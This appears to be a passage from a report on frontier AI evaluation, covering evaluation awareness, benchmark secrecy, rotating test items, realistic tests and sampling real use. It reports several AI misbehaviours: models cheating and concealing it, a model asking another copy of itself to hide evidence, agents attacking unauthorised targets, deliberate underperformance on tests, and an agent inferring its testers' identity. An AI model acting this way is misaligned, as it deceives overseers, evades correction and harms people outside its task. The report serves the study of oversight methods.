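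GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and tried to hide misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, which METR found partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious faults. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR saw it reason about the test environment. A low rate of misbehaviour on a future test will therefore need support from other evidence, such as OpenAI's monitoring of use by its own staff and a policy of not training models to keep suspicious thoughts out of their reasoning.

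Two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave conflicting results. On the test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack, Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while GPT-5.6 Sol often did. AISI then simulated a cyber task and found that Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* gives rates of 29.2% for Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and 6.3% for Sol. Someone who saw only OpenAI's result would have thought the problem was solved. The results may differ because Astra recognised one test more easily, because OpenAI trained away the behaviour only in situations like those in its own test, or because the two tests measure different things.

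Evaluation awareness is also a legal problem. Apollo Research (2026) points out that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires rigorous tests, methods that reduce the risk of deliberate underperformance, and safety margins for uncertainty. For example, if a developer must act when a model scores 60 on a dangerous skill, and experiments suggest a model could hide up to 15 points, a safety margin could require the developer to act at 45. The size of the margin is hard to justify because the experiments can only measure the kinds of concealment researchers have thought of.

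### What the repairs cost

Keeping test items secret is the strongest protection against exposure, but it also makes faulty items harder to find. Outsiders could examine SWE-bench Verified because its problems were public, while a private benchmark could have just as many bad items for years without outsiders noticing. Testers can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor see the items and by publishing each set when they retire it. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because anyone who tests a model through a company's servers sends that company the questions. METR will run its private tasks on open models only through providers that promise to keep no data.

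A monitor can instead keep a fixed core of test items and replace the rest in each edition. The core keeps scores comparable over time, and faster improvement on the core than on the new items is a sign that models have been exposed to the core. Detecting a small gap takes many items. With 100 core items, 100 new ones and success rates near 80%, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 points, so a gap of less than about 11 points could easily be chance. The core is also the part most likely to leak, because testers use it the longest.

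Models find it harder to recognize a test when it is more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. The setting resembles work that models already do. But a test that imitates today's coding assistant will look artificial when the product changes, and if the test is updated, its new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Realism is also hard to achieve. In April 2026, AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred one operator's identity and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research.

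Realistic tests can also cause damage outside the test. AISI has disclosed that agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed the security of its evaluations. Tighter isolation makes a test safer, but an environment cut off from the internet is also easier for a model to recognise as a test.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published by AISI on October 12, 2026, identifies the technical practices AISI considers most urgent and how it will develop them with industry. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, describes the guidance as a response to gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models. Common practices would help monitors most if developers applied them in the same way. If one company dropped cheating attempts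 and another counted them as failures, their results would not be comparable, even if both evaluations were careful.

Samples of real use avoid the recognition problem almost entirely, because there is no test to recognise. They have to be large, since even if a reviewer finds no serious misbehaviour in 30,000 independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The developer holds the records, privacy prevents outsiders from checking them, and a change in customers can affect the rate as much as a change in the model. A monitor could control for changes in customers by giving each new release the same set of old requests, with the users' consent and personal details removed. Those requests would gradually become dated, and a model might detect their age, so the monitor would have to compare them with a fresh sample from time to time.
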